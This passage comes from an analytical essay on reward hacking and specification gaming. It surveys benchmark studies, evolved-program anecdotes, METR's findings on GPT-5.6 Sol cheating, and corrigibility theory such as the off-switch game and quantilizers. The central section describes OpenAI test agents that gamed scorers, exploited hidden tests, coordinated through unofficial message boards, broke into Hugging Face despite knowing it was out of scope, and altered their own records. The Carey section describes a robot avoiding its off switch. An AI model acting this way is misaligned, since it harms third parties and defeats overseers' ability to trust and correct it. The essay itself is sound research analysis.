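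All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 attempts. If Anthropic measured them that way, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts. An earlier improvement looks much larger. In a passage quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 wrote expected answers directly into its code 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 69% less often. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own products, and the similar results from Zhong and colleagues are not fully independent, because Carlini works at Anthropic. But Thaman, an independent researcher, also measured a lower exploit rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that gaming can fall from one generation to the next.

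### Harder tasks

The hard tasks in the table above took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. All 13 models Thaman tested had a higher exploit rate on the hard version, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were too small to be significant on their own.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found something similar in text games. They gave models access to files containing planted shortcuts, such as the solution to a puzzle, and recorded whether the models used them. The researchers made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding discs. Use of the shortcuts increased with difficulty for most models and games.

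A model's skill was a much poorer guide to how often it hacked. In a wider comparison of 12 models, Gemma 4 31B won 39.6% of the games it played without hacking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3%, but their hack rates were nearly the same, at 9.0% and 9.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast fell between them in skill but had a hack rate of 28.5%. Roth and colleagues counted opening the solution file as a hack even if the model didn't use it, so the figures may include some harmless browsing.

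These results suggest that step 4 is incomplete. A more capable model is better at finding shortcuts, but it is also better at doing the task honestly, so it needs them less. On a fixed set of tasks, gaming may therefore fall as models improve. But people give better models different tasks, and if the work gets harder with each improvement, the need for shortcuts may stay the same or grow.

This depends on the shortcut staying easy while the task gets harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower rates of hacking on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and suggests that the difficulty also made the hacks harder to carry out.

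*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined much longer programming tasks, from a small parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, and the hidden ones combined them. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

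Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. Gaps also tended to be larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

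Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gap between visible and hidden test results in stronger models, which appears to show that gaming falls with capability. But the gap also reflects ordinary incompetence. One agent plainly gamed the tests by producing a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A programmer who honestly tries to build a database but makes a mistake in how its parts interact would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat both as reward hacking. Stronger models make fewer honest mistakes, so their gaps would shrink even if they were just as inclined to cheat.

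### Systematic or incoherent errors

Step 4 would matter less if the failures of advanced systems were mostly random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are by giving models the same question many times and dividing their errors into bias and variance. *Bias* is the error in a model's average behaviour, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the error that comes from behaving differently each time. They call the share of total error due to variance "error-incoherence".

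The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

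Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can be much higher for a better model because it fails only occasionally. Suppose a model passes a particular programming test in nine runs out of ten. Its average squared error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. A model that passes the test in only one run out of ten has an error of 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 10%. This effect makes comparisons between strong and weak models harder to interpret, but it can't explain the effect of longer reasoning, since the longer and shorter attempts had similar success rates.

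Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is a reasonable objection to Bostrom's patient, scheming machine, but a much weaker one to step 4, because the researchers believe none of their tasks had a seriously flawed specification.

If one did, they would expect part of the bias to come from the difference between the objective used in training and the one people intended. Greater capability should reduce the other errors, both random and systematic, but not this one. They worry that errors from bad specifications would then dominate. So their paper gives some reason to worry less about machines that acquire strange goals by accident, and more about omissions in the goals people give them.

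### What else changes along with capability

Nobody can make a commercial model more capable and leave everything else the same. A newer model usually has different training data and more reinforcement learning, and its developers have often trained it specifically not to cheat. The differences between companies in the results above are hard to explain otherwise. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found direct signs of this. Training models to follow instructions seemed to improve their understanding of what an evaluator would accept, while their safety training partly stopped them from using that knowledge.

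Earlier training also complicates laboratory experiments. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) explains that most major model families have been trained with reinforcement learning since DeepSeek-R1. A researcher who trains such a model on a flawed reward can't easily tell whether it learned to hack during the experiment or before it. The paper therefore uses two small models that predate this change, which makes its results easier to interpret but less informative about the largest systems.

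A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched models' reasoning for remarks about being tested and found very few. They regard their count as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it and most companies reveal only part of their models' reasoning. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. Newer models may therefore seem better behaved partly because they recognise the tests. Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse, if it takes an artificial test for a puzzle that it is meant to solve by finding the loophole.

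Finally, the tests themselves may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that models had increasingly been exposed to the benchmark's problems in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Some of the tests rejected programs that worked.

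SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement, had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had used, which nobody could have worked out from the task description.

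Faulty tests can distort the evidence in both directions. If a test rejects a correct program, a model that cheats gets a higher score than one that solves the task properly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. A ranking based on those scores would make the copiers seem more capable than they were, so anyone who used it to compare capability with cheating would find that the two rose together.

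A bad test can also make an honest model look dishonest. When a description is vague and a test is specific, a model may reasonably treat the test as evidence of what the user wants. To address this, Zhong and colleagues told models that the description took priority and discarded altered SWE-bench problems whose tests the original solution could still pass. Most benchmarks contain no such instruction, so a model that follows a mistaken test may be gaming the specification or may just have trusted the person who wrote the test.

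## Reported cases, from evolved programs to the agents of 2026

Most of the experiments described so far used flaws that researchers had planted or already knew about. In the reported cases, the flaw surprised the people who wrote or chose the specification, which makes these cases better evidence for step 1. They also help separate the two readings of the argument, because they often show whether a system predicted that a trick would work or only found it by chance.

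### Evolved programs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises from digital evolution, which includes genetic algorithms like the one that turned a timing circuit into a radio. A score called the fitness function determines which designs breed, and the process involves no planning. The table shows three of the cases.

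| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| Smooth braking for aircraft landing on a carrier | Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, as calculated by a simulator | Forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it recorded zero |

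The first two fitness functions were incomplete, since an empty list has nothing in the wrong order and a falling tower does move quickly for a moment. The braking score was sensible, but it relied on a simulator that mishandled very large numbers, so the calculated stress no longer reliably reflected real stress. Robert Feldt, who ran that experiment in 1997, had expected evolution to need many generations and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately.

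Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Falling over, for example, requires no limbs or coordination. This supports the earlier doubt about step 4, that a weak search may find the exploit before the intended solution.

Another researcher, Krcah, bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well just by being tall. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold, which looked like a great success until he watched them. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled over so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

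Krcah patched his specification much as Bostrom's imaginary programmers do, but he could watch the result and try again, losing almost nothing. The researchers who evolved repairs for faulty programs also eventually got what they wanted, by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. These cases therefore support step 1 but not step 5.

In the most instructive case, programs evolved that could evade a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received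 those inputs. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent.

None of Ofria's programs foresaw a test, though their behavior resembled that of Bostrom's machine, which behaves well until its makers stop testing it. The test deleted the fast programs whose speed showed during it and left those whose speed happened not to show. As with trip wires, a blind search can find a way past an inspection that is repeated many times, whereas Bostrom's machine would have to succeed the first time.

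### The boat race and Krakovna's list

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case from reinforcement learning. Clark and Amodei were training an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the race, so they included the game in a benchmark for racing games.

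The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. The timing shows that it had learned when a target would return, which is a very limited kind of foresight. It had found the lagoon by trial and error, and there is no sign that it had a concept of a race.

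The game's makers, not OpenAI, wrote the faulty score. They wrote it for people, who already know what a boat race is and mostly want to finish it. Clark and Amodei used it for a player without that knowledge. Lehman and colleagues make a similar point about program repair, where people write the tests with human programmers in mind. So an omission in a specification can be harmless for years and become important when somebody gives that specification to a different kind of user.

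Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind gathered cases like these from several older collections into a master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list is meant to include clear hacks and exclude solutions that are merely poor. It had about 60 entries by 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues published an article explaining the term "specification gaming" and sorting the cases by cause. They classed the boat as a failure of "reward shaping", the practice of giving an agent extra rewards for progress towards a goal. In such failures, the agent collects the extra rewards instead of reaching the goal. In another case, people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. It fooled the judges without any model of their beliefs, because it had learned only which positions won approval.

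Other entries come from faults in simulators, such as a walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argued that these cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a false assumption, often about something that never occurred to the designer. For example, the designers of a traffic system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security vulnerabilities that a clever enough agent could find. Designers also commonly assume that an agent cannot interfere with its own specification. The assumption that infrastructure is secure failed at OpenAI in July 2026, and hundreds of agents tried hard to interfere with their own specifications.

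### Models that reason about their score

A language model can read its instructions and work out how it will probably be scored before it acts. METR reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting flaws in its tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a set of small tests from the same year, included an adapted METR task and found the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. Another language model judged all the results using a single prompt, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

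A year later, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts.

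| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each choice depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, which is probably unfair in some cases. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them. Discarding them probably removes more of the tasks it would have failed, because models tend to cheat more on harder tasks. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other scores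 that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had hidden this material, so it had foreseen that a model might try to see it, but the model got it anyway. Using an early submission to learn something useful for a later one also takes some planning. These cases are better evidence for the prediction reading than the boat or the falling creatures.

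The model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI had reported incidents of its own, which reassured METR that OpenAI would probably notice more serious tendencies too. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Catching open cheating is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch careful cheating. METR also praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models it used internally. It published this assessment on 26 June 2026, the same day that agents in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations took control of part of the company's research infrastructure.

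### What the Hugging Face agents had to do

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. The METR report's investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI.

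The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a particular vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could develop such attacks by themselves, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

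ExploitGym included some impossible tasks by accident. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or only 22%. If both figures are right, models have passed at least 70 or so impossible tasks, presumably by some route the designers did not intend.

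OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. The impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

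### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn more about this check from other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face.

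OpenAI's scorer did not make the check. Any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack did not help even as a way to cheat.

METR's explanation is more convincing for the attack, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. OpenAI's explanation may well fit some agents earlier, when they were asking one another for published material about the evaluation.

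The agents predicted an inspection and planned for days how to get past it, which no evolved program or racing boat could do, but their prediction was wrong. Their designers had not foreseen that a group of agents might attempt this, but the agents knew less than the designers did about how the test worked. The prediction reading therefore needs to allow for a machine that plans well enough to do damage without understanding its situation better than people do.

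The case also complicates step 3. The agents were trying to satisfy a specification they had partly imagined, which was stricter than the real one. Some of them also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so a drive to maximise their own scores does not fully explain what they did. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit spread from there to unofficial channels. That would be faulty learning, although OpenAI also found that training had then rewarded some of the unofficial cooperation.

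### Acting against what they knew

METR read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the agents did not know they were hacking and might not have considered their work cheating.

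One agent refused to take part, on the grounds that the activity was malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

This is strong evidence against premise C of Loosemore's objection, that a machine will not carry out a plan it knows its designers would object to. The main weakness is that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. That bias would make the agents seem more innocent than they were, so it is unlikely to have produced the finding that they knew better.

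### Specification, containment and authorisation

The specification failed mainly outside the written instructions, which told the agents which vulnerability to use. The agents also understood that attacking another company was outside their task. One failure was that some tasks were impossible but the test gave credit only for a flag, so an agent gained nothing by correctly reporting that it could not get one.

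The other was training. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent went outside the interface to change the time and was also rewarded. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The rewards did not depend on agents using only permitted means, and training produced agents that neglected this condition, much as the five steps predict.

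OpenAI observes that developers often want a model to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to separate wanted shortcuts from unwanted ones in training. Krakovna and colleagues described this as a spectrum. Punishing every unexpected solution would therefore also remove some useful ones.

The amount of harm depended on containment. In a properly sealed environment, the same agents would have wasted a great deal of computing time trying to cheat on a test, but they would not have affected Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned for agents that might try to reach the internet, but not for a large group that would pool its discoveries over several days, or for undiscovered flaws in the software that formed part of the barrier. These omissions in the security design belong to the five steps only if "specification" is used broadly to cover the whole training environment.

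Authorisation is harder to assess. Nobody at OpenAI approved the attack, but the agents gave one another assignments, and METR thinks some agents may have treated these as instructions. In an ordinary workplace, a colleague's request does not make it acceptable to break into another firm. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate but apparently had not taught them well enough which requests from other agents carry authority.

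The incident is therefore best described as a specification failure in training that became a real attack because containment also failed. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* summarises as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions did conflict with the goals OpenAI had in mind, but much less with what its training had rewarded.

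OpenAI also points out that the agents lacked the protections of its commercial products. In a test it created after the incident, running the models with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on context. But OpenAI was measuring its own product, and even a very low rate can matter to a company that runs enormous numbers of agents.

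### How late OpenAI found out

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but its own chronology makes the combination look less rare. On 8 May, an agent in training that could not complete a spreadsheet task without internet access tried to get around the restriction. By 13 May, agents that needed a missing file were leaving notes for one another. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run.

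After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised the system they were using to communicate. It made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

In the attack, the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and by early the next morning they had spread through much of its infrastructure. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after the attack was over.

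This supports step 5, but only partly for Wiener's reason. The final stage may have been too fast for people to correct, but the behaviour behind it had been visible for two months. OpenAI was a little like a factory owner who sees too many bottles in his warehouse but does not realise what they mean.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations were all small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are different from the records METR received. The difference matters because people can intervene in time only if the records are accurate.

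### Counting cases

To learn from reported cases how often machines surprise their designers, somebody would also have to count the occasions when nothing strange happened.

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and the true share may be smaller. But among the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The low figure is relevant to how often an agent goes wrong on such a test, and the high one to what happens once agents can recruit one another.

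Most collections of cases don't count the times when nothing went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These show that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly.

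People who collect these cases also select for surprise. Lehman and colleagues appealed for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits". Krakovna's list excludes solutions that are merely disappointing. According to a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the list received a number of new submissions after it attracted attention, so its growth partly reflects that attention. Anyone who reads only such collections will overestimate how ingenious the typical failure is, because boring failures are seldom included.

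Catalogues can also make unlike cases look alike. The AI Incident Database classifies the *CoastRunners* boat as a "post-deployment" incident, although it was an experiment with a video game. A count of the database's entries would give the boat the same weight as an accident that injured somebody.

Hindsight affects both sides of the argument. Lehman and colleagues warn that a trick often seems obvious once someone has explained it, so readers may underestimate how surprising it was. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer. OpenAI's staff had to judge the alert of 27 June among all their other alerts, without knowing what would follow, so the list of missed signs above makes their task look easier than it was.

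The explanation of a case can change too. In July, Fortune described agents that were innocently looking for answers. A month later, METR described agents that knew they were cheating and wanted to understand the scorer. METR's account rests on far more evidence, but OpenAI chose the period under investigation, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators looked at only about a week of events. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note saying so.

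METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, so that they can test an explanation by removing the supposed cause, such as the impossible tasks, and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Its own investigators could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

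## Proposed remedies and how they have fared

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the five steps. Stuart Russell and his colleagues want machines that treat their instructions as incomplete, which would weaken step 3 and give people more chances to intervene at step 5. Quantilizers address step 4 by limiting how hard a machine searches. Developers use reward models and written constitutions to fill the omissions in step 2. They also repair faults as they find them, and have started to hand some of this work to machines. Few people want to prevent step 1, because unforeseen solutions are much of what makes these machines useful.

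### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses this idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the parameters that determine it, so the robot can do well only by learning about her preferences from her actions.

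Watching a person may not be enough for a robot to learn what she wants. If she fills a kettle, she might want tea or coffee, and a robot that gave the two equal odds beforehand will still do so after watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this doubt can remain even when people choose perfectly, if the actions that are best for their real goal are also best for another.

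In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that in larger versions of the game, the best strategy is for the human to teach the robot by choosing actions that reveal her preferences, such as taking out the teapot first, and for the robot to interpret those actions as lessons. With earlier methods, the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of preferences the human might have. Malik and colleagues removed that exponential factor, though their games were still far simpler than ordinary life.

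### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

In an example with invented figures, the machine running a bottle factory has a plan to double production. It assigns an 80% chance to the plan being worth 10 to the owner and a 20% chance to it being worth -30. The owner knows which is true.

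| Machine's choice | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than going ahead, because the owner would prevent an expected loss of 6 (20% of 30). The machine keeps the off switch working because the owner's decision is evidence of what he wants, so it doesn't need a special rule about off switches. It would not have this reason if it treated being switched off as a random event.

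Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

The factory owner can also make mistakes. If he decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*, so the machine should still wait if he is wrong less than about 43% of the time. But if the machine is 99% sure that the plan is good, waiting is better only if he is wrong less than about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error.

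As an advanced machine learns more about what people want, it has less reason to defer to them. That is reasonable if it has learned correctly, but its owners need the off switch most when it is confident and wrong about what people want.

The game also assumes that there is no penalty for waiting. If a delay reduced the factory's payoff by more than 6, the machine would go ahead without asking, so the result gives less protection with the fast machines that worried Wiener. The game further assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

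Designers can't solve these problems by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want can't choose useful plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that stronger incentives to defer reduced the value the robot produced, and reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine is sure of the wrong thing

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the theorem assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. In his example, a robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the human has. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its program, so it calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

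The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's preferences, as Russell recommends. But it rates the risky plan higher in both cases, so nothing she tells it about her preferences will change its choice. In 5% of games it loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game is worth more than 2, the human would be better off without the robot.

An off switch doesn't help, because being switched off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2. Carey then supposes that the designers build the robot to obey the switch automatically. The human can order the safe plan, and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, it will take it.

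Designers could reward the robot for accepting being switched off. If the reward is too large, a robot with no fault will switch itself off too, and be useless. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, it accepts the switch only as long as avoiding the switch would reduce its total reward. Even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

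Carey says that a wrong prior (the beliefs the robot starts with) would have the same effect as the sign error. Suppose a machine designs circuits, and none of the possible preferences its designers listed gives any weight to fire safety. The machine is then certain that fire safety doesn't matter. If the owner rejects a circuit because it might catch fire, the machine will attribute his decision to some other preference or to a mistake.

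This brings back step 2 in a milder form. The designers no longer have to say which preferences are right, but they still have to think of the right ones and include them among the possibilities. Carey chose the one-in-ten error rate for illustration, so his example doesn't show how common such faults would be. But his broader point is convincing. People want an off switch for when something else has gone wrong, so a switch that works only when the machine's beliefs are sound is a weak safeguard.

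### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies the same idea to a reward the designer has already written. The machine treats that reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and works out which true rewards could have led her to write it. The key assumption, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment.

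Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot and tests it in a warehouse with concrete and carpeted floors. She doesn't mention water, because there isn't any. If the robot later came to a pond and took the reward literally, it would count water as harmless and drive through whenever that was shorter. But she would have written the same reward whether or not she minded the robot getting wet, so the reward is no evidence about whether she minds, and the robot should go around the pond.

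Uncertainty about its reward would not by itself make a robot go around a pond. If the robot thought that crossing was equally likely to be worth +10 and −10, the average would be zero, and a robot that maximised the average would cross to save a few seconds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine that cannot learn anything more about its reward can replace its uncertainty with the average and behave exactly the same. The off-switch robot defers because it can learn from the human's decision. Inverse reward design needs an extra rule to avoid situations where the reward is very uncertain. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version that instead asks the user about these situations, and reports that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in its original experiments.

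The method depends on the designer having checked the reward in the training environment. It would not have helped with OpenAI's boat race, because the game's score was already faulty there. A machine that assumed the score had been chosen well for that game would conclude that circling the lagoon was close to what its designers wanted. The extra caution is also a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't mention can do little in an unfamiliar place.

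All the evidence for these methods comes from theorems and small simulations. They show that a machine can have a reason to defer, but not how to give a large language model the right kind of uncertainty.

### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed leaving the specification imperfect and limiting how far a machine can exploit it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her *quantilizer*, which works as follows:

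1. The designers choose a distribution of actions that they trust, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take them.
2. The machine ranks these actions by how well it expects them to score.
3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction, *q*, of the distribution and picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Keeping only the top-scoring fraction *q* of actions can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the machine imitated the trusted distribution. Suppose one human proposal in 10,000 would be disastrous. With *q* = 0.1, the machine would choose a disastrous one at most once in 1,000 times, and with *q* = 0.01, at most once in 100. A machine that always chose the highest-scoring proposal might choose a disastrous one every time.

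In the earlier example, a language model had two common answers, one better than the other, and a rare bad answer that its flawed reward model scored highest. A quantilizer would give these results.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average score from the reward model | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

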